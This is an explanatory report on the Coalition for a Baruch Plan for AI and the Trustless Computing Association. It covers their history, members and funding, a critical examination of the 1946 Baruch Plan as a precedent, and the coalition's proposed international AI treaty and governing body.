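# The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI and the Trustless Computing Association

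## Who is behind the coalition, and how did a computer-security association come to propose an AI treaty?

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is a small group of non-governmental organisations and individual advisers. It campaigns for a binding global treaty on artificial intelligence, led by the United States and China, and for an international body with the power to ban dangerous AI. Above all, it wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It is named after the Baruch Plan, a proposal by the United States to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority.

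Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who divides his time between Rome and Zurich, convened the coalition in 2024 through the Trustless Computing Association (TCA). He had founded the TCA, a Swiss non-profit, about ten years earlier to make phones and computers that even a hostile government could not break into. Nearly all the published history of the two organisations comes from them or from Guerreschi, and outside sources confirm only parts of it.

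### Global democracy first, computers second

Guerreschi's interest in world government came before his interest in security. The Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey* begins in 2000, when he met Troy Davis and spent six months in New York as Davis's deputy at the World Citizen Foundation. Davis's father, Garry, had interrupted the UN General Assembly in Paris in November 1948 to call for a world constituent assembly. A constituent assembly is a meeting of delegates with a mandate to write a founding charter, which they adopt by an agreed majority rather than unanimously. Guerreschi has been looking for a way to start one since 2000.

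Guerreschi turned to computing as a means to that end. After a year at 4thpass, an early mobile app-store company, he founded Participatory Technologies in 2004 to build open-source software for political participation. The Telematics Freedom Foundation followed in 2007, with a statute that promised to give its platform's users control of the organisation once there were 10,000 of them. Guerreschi also says he was chief executive of Open Media Park and that its valuation rose from €3 million to €21 million during his time there.

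A political party can publish the code of its online participation platform, but its members cannot know that the server runs that code. Guerreschi's answer was the "CivicRoom", a server room overseen by five citizens who act somewhat like a jury. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, Guerreschi concluded that the weakness went much deeper, into processors, random-number generators and the committees that set standards. That conclusion led to the founding of the TCA, which Guerreschi dates to 2014 and the association's own history dates to 2015.

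### The certification body

"Trustless" means that a user should not have to trust any single person or component. The system has to stay safe even if a chip designer, factory or system administrator betrays its users. Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018), in *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, applied this rule to each critical stage in the life of a product and to the certifying body itself. They wanted open designs and far more expert review relative to a system's complexity, which in practice meant removing features until the system was small enough to review. Splitting secrets across several jurisdictions would keep any one country from unlocking the system alone.

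The proposal is unusual in that it would give police and other government agencies a controlled way to get access. Guerreschi and Dhawan blamed poor security mostly on powerful governments, which they said keep devices weak so that they can hack them in investigations. Under their proposal, a certified provider would instead keep keys or data in escrow, offline. An agency that wanted access would submit a request, and the provider's process would check it against the law and international human rights and grant access only if it passed. Providers would have to offer this even where no law required it.

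It is doubtful that such a scheme can work. A store of keys gives attackers a target that a system without escrow does not have, and the two authors conceded an "inevitable added risk". They argued that the safeguards protecting the rest of the system would reduce this risk enough to leave users safer than with any alternative. Testing that claim would require a working system, and the association has not reported one. As of October 2024, the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* claimed governance designs, a proof-of-concept device and the design of much of the supply chain.

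An outside account, Digital Watch's *Building the trustless computing certification body* (2019), summarises a session that Guerreschi moderated in April 2019 at the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva. He proposed two devices in one, for private and for public life, and pointed to aviation and nuclear energy as fields where strong oversight bodies already manage complex systems. Jorn Erbguth, a privacy and blockchain specialist, agreed that present systems are insecure by design and thought that changing them would take strong political will. Lennig Pedron, president of an organisation called ICON, supported certification and warned that it would not be easy. The summary does not mention lawful access, the hardest part of the plan.

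The association's main public activity was its conference series, Free and Safe in Cyberspace, which began in Brussels in 2015. The association counts eleven editions by spring 2023, with more than 120 participants. It launched the certification body "in its preliminary form" at the eighth edition, held in Geneva in 2021. The body was meant to become an intergovernmental organisation, and its founding partners were to pay an average of two million Swiss francs each. The association reports that nine states and three intergovernmental organisations expressed interest, and that officials from six more states attended its 2023 events as prospective partners. In October 2024, it had yet to select the founding partners.

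A start-up, TRUSTLESS.AI, tried to turn the designs into a product, with money from private investors. It joined a Geneva accelerator in September 2018, and both the company and the association moved to Switzerland soon after. Despite the company's name, the product was a secure communication device, two millimetres thick, that a minister or diplomat could carry in a leather wallet or have built into the back of a phone. The company closed in September 2023.

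### The turn to AI

By then the association had changed course. It dates this "pivot" to March 2023 and gives two reasons. Governments had been slow to take up its first offer because they were reluctant to face how exposed their own communications were, which it attributes to an "ostrich effect". AI capabilities had also risen sharply, increasing demand for control systems that rival powers could all trust. The association therefore moved the secure phone down its list and made its first priority a platform for controlling critical AI systems, including their access, security monitoring and firmware updates.

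The 2018 position paper already named a security baseline for the most critical parts of advanced AI systems as one purpose of certification. On 28 June 2023, the association expanded the scale of its work on AI by launching the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a programme for three new intergovernmental organisations to govern AI and digital communications. Its pages give both March and June as the start because the association changed its priorities in the spring and launched the programme in the summer.

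The nuclear comparison followed within months. In October 2023 the Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* suggested that even Vladimir Putin might agree to a "Baruch or Gromyko Plan for AI" (Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal in 1946). That month the association also called for a constituent assembly on AI.

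The coalition is the association's Harnessing AI Risk Initiative under a new name. From 23 April to 1 July 2024, the association collected signatures for an "emerging Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative". It then announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which Guerreschi described in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* as the new main vehicle for the initiative's aims and methods. The coalition launched publicly on 18 December 2024, a date Guerreschi (2025) confirmed six weeks later in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*.

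Guerreschi gave different dates in an early funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, which put the announcement in September 2024 and the launch on "December 18th, 2025". The year must be a mistake, since the same appeal refers to "President-Elect Trump" and to a summit planned for spring 2025. The September date is harder to explain, since the association's own pages consistently give July.

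Two ideas carried over from the earlier work. The certification body became the IT Security Agency, one of three agencies in the proposed AI organisation, and the constituent assembly that Garry Davis had wanted in 1948 became the recommended way of writing the treaty. The attitude to great powers changed much more. The certification body would hold applications from the United States, China and Israel until all three had applied, to protect its neutrality. The 2024 open call likewise sought a critical mass of varied states. By 2026 Guerreschi was writing that everything lay "in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

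### Members, advisers and signatories

The coalition counts ten member organisations. Five have names in Guerreschi's 2026 description of it, and the same five appear in the Trustless Computing Association's *Partners*:

- The World Federalist Movement, founded in 1947, which convened the NGO campaign for the International Criminal Court.
- PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.
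- AItreaty.org, which Tolga Bilge founded and which gathered experts' signatures for an AI treaty.
- The International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which Wendell Wallach of Yale and the Carnegie Council founded and co-leads.
- The European Center for Peace and Development, a teaching and research institution connected with the UN's University for Peace.

With the TCA, these make six, which matches the "six founding partners" in the early funding appeal. The appeal also reports growth to ten organisations but doesn't name the new ones. The coalition refers readers to its team page for the full list.

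Guerreschi's phrase "ten international NGOs" is generous even for the organisations that are named. When the association listed its partners, the International Congress was dormant, and neither it nor AItreaty.org was yet an NGO. Wallach also sat on the TCA's board. That leaves three established outside organisations among the founders. The oldest is the World Federalist Movement, and it is unclear whether the whole movement joined or only its Transnational Working Group on AI. The partner list includes the movement as a whole, but in 2026 Guerreschi named only the working group. A submission to the UN from the movement confirms that the working group exists and that Robert Whitfield chairs it.

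PauseAI has confirmed its membership independently in *CBPAI*, a notice to its own community that also asks for volunteers to help with organisation and communications. The evidence for the other four is Guerreschi's word and his list of people who had each given the coalition at least 20 hours. Bilge, Wallach, Whitfield and PauseAI's leader, Joep Meindertsma, are all on the list, with between 60 and 130 hours each. The entries add up to about 1,800 hours, of which 750, or roughly two-fifths, are Guerreschi's own.

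The coalition's advisers are a separate group, which it says numbers more than 40. Guerreschi says they include a former chief cryptologist of the US National Security Agency, a former chief economist of the World Economic Forum, and an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton. They advise as individuals, several of them retired from the posts in question, and their advice does not commit the NSA or Princeton to anything. Guerreschi also states that the well-known AI figures he quotes in favour of the Baruch model, including Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, do not belong to the coalition.

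Forty people signed the Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), including Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister, and Marco Landi, a former president of Apple. No organisations signed. Signing made people "members" of the earlier coalition, with no legal obligation. A few, such as Wallach, went on to work for the present coalition, but having signed in the spring of 2024 does not show that a person supports what the coalition does now.

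The most impressive institutions in the association's records are the least connected with AI policy. The German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, the cryptography group at KU Leuven and the IT-security certification agencies of Austria and Italy joined research projects on secure computing in 2015 and 2016, and the association lists them as past partners.

### Legal form and money

The TCA is a Swiss non-profit association. The coalition had no legal form of its own at first, and is now an Italian non-profit with the suffix ETS (*ente del Terzo settore*, or third-sector body). An American organisation, Anti Entropy, acts as its fiscal sponsor, meaning it can receive donations on the coalition's behalf. The coalition has no office. On its current fundraising page, it puts its spending at about $7,500 a month, which pays for a full-time executive director, Guerreschi, and a part-time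 chief operating officer.

The Trustless Computing Association had been short of money for years. In *Funding*, it credits two EU bodies, one private donor and TRUSTLESS.AI with supporting its earlier work, and describes the 2024 AI initiative as purely voluntary. The coalition's first appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, raised nothing.

Since then the coalition has reported $70,000 in funding: $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025, and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, through Manifund, in October 2025. Austin Chen approved the second gift for Manifund and asked Kidd for more context, and Kidd promised to supply it the next day. A year later, Guerreschi was still asking for it.

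Around June 2026 Guerreschi wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just notified the coalition of a further $45,000 grant. The later total of $70,000 leaves it out, though he had rewritten the page in the meantime. The payment may not have arrived, or the total may cover only the work that the earlier grants paid for. The first grant came in February 2025, and $70,000 would last a little over nine months at $7,500 a month, which suggests that the total omits some funding. Either spending was lower for much of that time or other donors filled the gap. Guerreschi mentions "past donors" without giving amounts.

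The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records do not resolve the matter. Neither its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) nor its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the coalition or the TCA, but both describe their tables as covering only "most" of the final recommendations. The fund's list of 2026 grants omits the coalition but includes about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, a coalition member.

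One possible explanation is that the $60,000 came from what the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls Speculation Grants. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, individuals with their own budgets make these quick awards outside the main process. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses these individuals. A recipient that later failed to win a recommendation might therefore never appear in the fund's tables. If that happened, the $60,000 shows that at least one of these individuals approved the request, but not that the coalition won a recommendation in the main process. In late 2026 the coalition was asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and seeking a round of about $800,000 from institutional funders.

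## What was the Baruch Plan, and does its history support the coalition's argument?

The coalition bases its case on the history of the Baruch Plan. Guerreschi argues that if the United States could offer in 1946 to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs, governments facing a comparable danger from AI could do something as bold. He also argues that the offer failed because of the veto, and that a better way of making treaties would avoid the same failure. The United States did make the offer, but the evidence for his account of why it failed is much weaker.

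### From the scientists' report to Baruch's speech

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Most of the ideas came from the committee's consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants thought inspection alone could not stop countries from making bombs. In the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every "dangerous" activity itself, meaning any with a military use. Countries could still run power stations on fuel the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. The Authority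 would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

The consultants estimated that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. Other countries could use that year to respond, by war if necessary. The consultants saw their plan as a warning device and left punishment out of it.

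President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report. He left mining and refining to private industry. The Authority would own or manage only activities that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this addition, apparently because they thought it unworkable.

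The plan would introduce international control in stages, starting with a survey of raw materials in every country. The United States would hand over information and plants as the Authority became ready for them, and would give up its bombs last. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb. Baruch gave no date for this. In July 1946 Truman told him that the country should not "throw away our gun" before it was sure that others could not arm.

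### The Soviet answer and three years of deadlock

Gromyko replied on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, and reversed the order of Baruch's plan. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Governments would consider measures of control only after the ban was in force, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023), Guerreschi called Gromyko's plan "even more ambitious" than Baruch's. That is fair on disarmament, but Gromyko was so vague about control that one historian whom Wu quotes considered his proposal "no plan at all".

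On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council could not agree and sent the matter back in March 1947. The Commission produced a second report that September, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the Commission admitted that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

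### The lessons the coalition draws

In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) said that "the unthinkable" became formal American policy less than a year after Hiroshima. He is correct, as the interval was just over ten months. The coalition's best lesson from this history is that ideas which normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough. Zaidi and Dafoe reach much the same conclusion, but add that such support can be "tenuous and cynical". They say that by mid-1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had, and that it kept negotiating only for propaganda.

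In the same speech, Guerreschi said that the plan came about "not so much because of Hiroshima" as because scientists foresaw how far the weapons would spread and grow. He was answering people who think that only an AI catastrophe will move governments. Some scientists did see the danger early. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control in 1944, and two senior American science officials warned that September that other countries could catch up within four years. But Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, and serious work on international control began only after Hiroshima had made the bomb public. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the scientists' campaigning, but also fear of atomic attack and the experience of a terrible war. Because the events of 1946 followed a disaster, they can't show that foresight alone is enough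 to move governments.

Guerreschi illustrated the scientists' foresight with a false claim, that by 1951 both powers "were already making bombs 3000 times more destructive than Hiroshima". The United States did not test a hydrogen bomb until November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed later. A bomb 3,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's would yield about 45 megatons, more than four times the yield of the 1952 American device. The Soviet Union conducted the first test that large in 1961. The scientists were right that much bigger bombs were coming. Guerreschi used the false figure again in the speech as a yardstick for the growth of AI.

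He also said that the plan "would have amounted to nothing less than a federal and democratic world government", and repeated this the same month. Guerreschi wrote in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a Baruch Plan* that the new body's powers would eventually extend to biological and chemical weapons. Baruch had wanted to negotiate on all weapons, but Byrnes told him this would be "a serious mistake". The Commission later expressed only a hope that atomic control might lead to control of other weapons of mass destruction.

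An authority confined to atomic energy would not have been a world government. It is also unclear what would have made it democratic, since Guerreschi himself describes a board of eleven states modelled on the Security Council. But there is some truth behind the exaggeration, because the Commission wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every member country, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider the proposals of the time much more intrusive than the UN Charter.

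More recently, Guerreschi has presented Truman as a pragmatic president who proposed the treaty on the day Trump was born, in "a very similar political context". The plan was presented that day, though by Baruch rather than Truman. The political context was very different, because the United States and the Soviet Union had just won a world war as allies and only the United States had the bomb. Truman's commitment is also uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe think he was attracted to international control in early 1946 but lost interest within months, after deciding that concessions would not work with the Soviet Union.

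### Was it the veto?

In a 2024 speech, Guerreschi said the plan failed "to pass the veto of each of the 5 UN veto-holding members". Taken literally, this is false, because the United States, Britain, France and China all supported the Commission's report in December 1946, and only the Soviet Union cast a veto in 1948. He may have meant only that the plan needed the consent of all five and did not get it, which is true.

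The larger problem is that Guerreschi's lesson confuses two uses of the veto. Baruch and Gromyko were arguing about whether a country could veto its own punishment after the treaty was in force. The coalition proposes a constituent assembly that does not need unanimity, which would change how countries agree on a treaty in the first place. No voting rule could have made Stalin sign. The plan won large majorities in the Commission and then, in 1948, in the General Assembly, but neither vote brought the Soviet Union any closer to accepting it. Guerreschi agrees that the participation of all five permanent members would be "very important and even essential", but he wants their approval to come at the end of the process. The 1948 vote suggests that a majority does little to persuade a great power that considers the text hostile.

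Some accounts treat the veto as central. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the Soviet Union abstained in 1946 because it was unwilling to give up its veto. Wu also thinks Baruch's stubbornness about it did harm. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote, and the American side did not explore the offer. Wu blames Baruch for this too, although Baruch had resigned after the December vote. But Zaidi and Dafoe call the veto "strategically irrelevant", as Acheson and others argued at the time. If a great power had broken the treaty, the other countries could have gone to war over it whatever the Security Council decided.

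The order of steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The survey would have exposed its uranium at the start, while the United States went on making bombs and could still withdraw. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

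Better drafting could not easily have solved the problem of inspection. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and several American generals favoured bombing them. The Soviets also had reason to distrust the Authority because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. A physicist advising the Soviet delegation expected any such organisation to be American in practice.

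Probably neither government wanted the deal enough to overcome these problems. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The general who had run the American wartime bomb project was telling people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, which gave the United States little reason to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. They themselves find that Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control, but that the consultants behind the original report believed in it.

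Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that a better process would have saved the plan. They think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power. Guerreschi seems to know their work, since his 2023 essay recommends an analysis of the plan by "Allan Poe" of Google DeepMind, evidently meaning Allan Dafoe.

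### Uranium and computer chips

The planners of 1946 could hope to control the bomb by controlling uranium and plutonium, because nobody can make a bomb without one or the other, and producing enough of either took enormous plants. Training the most advanced AI has a similar bottleneck, since it requires huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. In 2024 Guerreschi put Taiwan's share of AI chip production at 80 to 90 per cent. An international body could plausibly count these chips and license the data centres.

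The resemblance weakens once training is finished. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A thief can copy this file without the owner losing it, then run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. The consultants expected about a year's warning after the seizure of an atomic plant, but there might be no warning after a theft of weights.

Control also depends on telling dangerous uses from harmless ones. The consultants relied on denaturing for this, which did not work. The distinction is harder to make with AI, because the same chips, and often the same model, can be used for medicine or a cyberattack. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, another difference is that governments owned and funded early atomic technology, whereas private firms develop most AI and already sell it around the world. They also note that a country sure of striking back gains little from more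 warheads, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing an advantage. Guerreschi concedes part of this. He expects the spread of dangerous AI to be much harder to prevent, and in 2023 he said that whoever defines the safety rules for AI will also gain commercially, which he thought was not true of nuclear technology.

The parallel can still help the coalition, because it shows that influential people in a country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon seriously considered giving it up. A proposal of this size is therefore not absurd on its face. Some of the differences even favour a deal on AI. China already has advanced AI, while the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think a more equal balance would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* sets the Baruch Plan beside the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which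 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits once both were heavily armed.

However, that later success may be an argument for a less ambitious plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The obvious example of such enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had proposed.

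### The people the coalition cites

Guerreschi names five prominent figures outside the coalition who, he says, have "independently called for or endorsed" the Baruch model for AI. His evidence varies a good deal from one to the next:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, called the plan "an important avenue to explore" in a podcast in July 2024.
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested it as a model for governing AI, according to a report in *The Economist* in May 2023.
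- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested it in a podcast in December 2023. He also has a role in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the coalition's main funder.
- Ian Hogarth, of the UK's AI Safety Institute, "referenced" the plan as a model.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, also "referenced" it.

Guerreschi calls this a "consensus", but by his own summary, Bengio recommended exploring the idea, and a reference by Hogarth or Bostrom need not be an endorsement. Bengio has also made a different proposal. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he presents a group of laboratories as a "plan B" in case regulation fails to stop misuse or loss of control, whereas Baruch's Authority was meant to be the regulator.

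## What treaty and what international body does the coalition propose?

The coalition wants a single international organisation to both regulate and build AI. Most of the design comes from the coalition's predecessor, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. Guerreschi's 2023 plan called for three separate organisations, but by the spring of 2024 the initiative was proposing three agencies within a single federal body.

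### The three agencies

The AI Safety Agency would set worldwide safety standards and enforce a ban on researching, developing, training or deploying dangerous AI. In the 2023 version, it would also have coordinated intelligence agencies. Guerreschi believes that informal cooperation between those agencies did more than the International Atomic Energy Agency to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in the early decades.

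Nobody would know exactly what the ban covered until the organisation existed. According to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute*, one of the organisation's first tasks would be to write a "measurable, arbitrary definition" of safe AGI and to update it regularly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) "Arbitrary" seems to mean that the organisation would have to choose how much risk of catastrophe to accept, because proving an AI perfectly safe may be impossible. States, companies and citizens could do as they liked within the definition. Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but governments would have to sign before they knew which of their own projects would be illegal.

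The 2024 design did not rule out superintelligence. According to *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, the organisation might one day relax its rules on loss of control, or "even intentionally unleash a Superintelligence", if safety research had advanced or if someone else seemed likely to release a more dangerous one. The coalition now takes a harder line. In early 2026 Guerreschi wrote that a treaty would be good only if it reliably prevented superintelligence and grave misuse and reduced the concentration of power and wealth. But he also understood why many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that ruled out all its benefits.

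Two related drafts are clearer on this point. Article I of a treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids its parties to develop superintelligence "by any means". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would eventually lift its ban. Its suggested conditions include a record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, over several years. The 2024 design left the decision to the organisation's judgement.

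The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would develop highly capable AI under human control and try to lead the world in it, or at least share the lead. States would govern the Lab. AI companies would contribute staff and intellectual property in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to what the Lab built. Outside investors might receive non-voting shares, and dividends would go to member states and directly to their citizens. The Lab would publish most of its critical source code, but not dangerous model weights. Experts chosen by member states would review those weights in confidence alongside independent researchers, much as a parliamentary committee reviews secret intelligence.

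*Global Public Benefit AI Lab* put the initial investment at $15 billion or more and predicted that the Lab would support itself within three to four years. It also predicted that the sum would have to grow five- to tenfold every year for the Lab to keep up, unless much more efficient designs appeared. At those rates, $15 billion would grow to between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion after two years, and between $1.9 trillion and $15 trillion after three. In June 2024, however, Guerreschi gave "over 15 billion dollars" as the long-term cost of the Lab and the whole treaty organisation together.

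Around the end of 2024, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI raised the figure for the Lab to "several hundred billion dollars" without explaining the change. The new figure is more realistic for a laboratory meant to compete with the largest AI companies, but it makes the financing much harder. The plan relies on project finance, in which lenders expect repayment from a project's own income. That method suits dams and power stations, which cost a lot upfront and then earn steadily for decades. The Lab would need several times more money each year just to keep up with its competitors.

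The IT Security Agency, successor to the TCA's certification body, would develop and certify systems for confidential diplomacy, control of the most advanced AI, and other critical infrastructure, including social media. Guerreschi argued in 2023 that many nuclear treaties had failed partly because nobody could establish beyond dispute whether a country had broken them. Equipment that rival governments all trusted could help establish this.

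### How the treaty would come about

In 2024 the plan for writing the treaty had six steps:

1. At least seven states from different parts of the world, helped by NGOs, agree on a mandate for a constituent assembly and on rules for electing it.
2. They invite all other states. The United States and China may apply at any stage, but neither one's membership takes effect until the other joins.
3. Delegates meet in Geneva for about two months. Citizens of the participating states elect 20 per cent of them directly, and a random draw selects another 5 per cent. Governments would presumably appoint the rest.
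4. The delegates adopt a charter by majority or supermajority, with votes weighted mainly by population and GDP.
5. The charter becomes binding once 65 per cent of the participating states ratify it.
6. Periodic conventions review the charter. GDP gradually stops counting towards votes as the members bring literacy and internet access to nearly all their citizens.

The first seven states would get temporary economic and voting advantages as a reward for starting. If no other states joined, five ratifications would bring the charter into force. An undated sketch, *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, proposed a higher threshold of 30 states with at least 20 per cent of the world's population, with a question mark after each number. The 2024 plan had no minimum population, which made it easier to start but would have given the founders a weaker claim to act for the world.

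Guerreschi had hoped to settle the election rules by the end of 2024 and hold the assembly in 2025. When the coalition wrote its first funding appeal, around the end of 2024, it still aimed to find enough states to begin.

### The American precedent

The coalition's model is the making of the US Constitution. In September 1786, delegates from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. They were too few to settle anything, so they called for a larger convention, which met in Philadelphia in 1787 and wrote a new constitution. The existing agreement between the states, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen legislatures to approve any amendment. The Philadelphia delegates ignored that rule and declared that nine ratifications would be enough.

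In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention ...?*, Guerreschi and Savio take this as proof that a few states can begin something that all later join. It is a good precedent for avoiding a unanimity rule. However, the nine ratifications established the Constitution only "between the States so ratifying the Same". The new government started work in 1789 without North Carolina, which joined that November, or Rhode Island, which held out until May 1790. By then the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island.

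The early United States could manage without Rhode Island for a year, but a worldwide ban on dangerous AI would fail if either the United States or China stayed out. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* accepts that the safety goals depend on both countries, but argues that the other members would still gain advanced industrial AI, more digital independence and a stronger position in negotiations. Those are reasons to join an industrial alliance, which the organisation would be if both superpowers stayed out.

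The rule that the United States and China may join only together creates another problem. It keeps the organisation from becoming a tool of either country, but it also lets each keep the other out by refusing to join. The plan is designed to avoid vetoes, yet this rule would give each country a veto over the part that matters most for safety.

The 2024 plan offered outsiders rewards for joining but no clear penalty for staying out. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes the kind of pressure Rhode Island faced. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. Penalties could then escalate to sanctions and finally to complete economic isolation. A coalition of smaller states could hardly do this to the United States or China, though those two countries together could do it to almost any other country.

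### How weighted votes might work

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative named population and GDP as the main factors but gave no formula. The simplest formula would average a state's share of each. The table does this with rounded 2025 estimates, from the United Nations for population and the International Monetary Fund for GDP at market exchange rates, and assumes that every country takes part. It includes Trinidad and Tobago as the small state because Guerreschi credits it with helping to start the campaign for the International Criminal Court.

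| State | Share of world population | Share of world GDP | Starting vote (average) | Vote once GDP no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| China | 17.2% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| India | 17.8% | 3.5% | 10.7% | 17.8% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Under this illustrative formula, the United States and China would together start with nearly a third of the votes. As GDP stopped counting, the American share would fall by almost three-quarters and China's would rise slightly. It is hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying that. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative was willing to give AI superpowers "substantial more voting weight", which would partly address the problem, but Guerreschi and Savio suggested only "moderately higher" decision-making power. Neither explained how long the extra votes would last after GDP stopped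 counting.

The American precedent offers little support for weighting, because each state delegation at the Philadelphia convention had one vote, whatever the state's size or wealth. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative instead compared weighting with the limited franchise of the early United States, where by its count only one adult in eight could vote. If each country had one vote, Trinidad and Tobago would have about 0.5 per cent of the votes in a full assembly, some 25 times its weighted share.

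### From seven states to two powers

In January 2025 Guerreschi argued against relying on the United States and China to define the treaty. He said that nobody outside the talks could judge their progress until the text was public, and that other countries would refuse to obey very strict bans and inspections unless they had helped write them. He wanted a constituent assembly, adapted for "geopolitical realism" to give powerful states more influence and a larger share of the benefits.

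A year later he wanted Trump and Xi to lead. He argued that even a perfect treaty signed by a hundred other countries would achieve nothing without the United States and China, that Xi was unlikely to accept a treaty led by others, and that Trump certainly would not. He also thought there was too little time for a slower approach. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI calls this change, from approaching many states to persuading the people around Trump, a "major strategic pivot".

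The change is only partial. As early as 2023, Guerreschi accepted that a few key countries, companies and intelligence agencies might have to act first on urgent safety measures, and in its first funding appeal, the coalition aimed to win over both the superpowers and a group of smaller states. He was also right that the 2024 plan had no convincing way to bring in the superpowers. The coalition did change who would write the treaty, and this weakens its claim to global democracy.

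In 2023 Guerreschi criticised the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations as "largely a ratification of a draft" that the winners of the Second World War had already agreed. A treaty that Trump and Xi negotiate and other countries then join would fit the same description. An assembly could revise the text afterwards, but in 2026 he promised only "a more effective treaty-making model" and did not explain what role an assembly would play.

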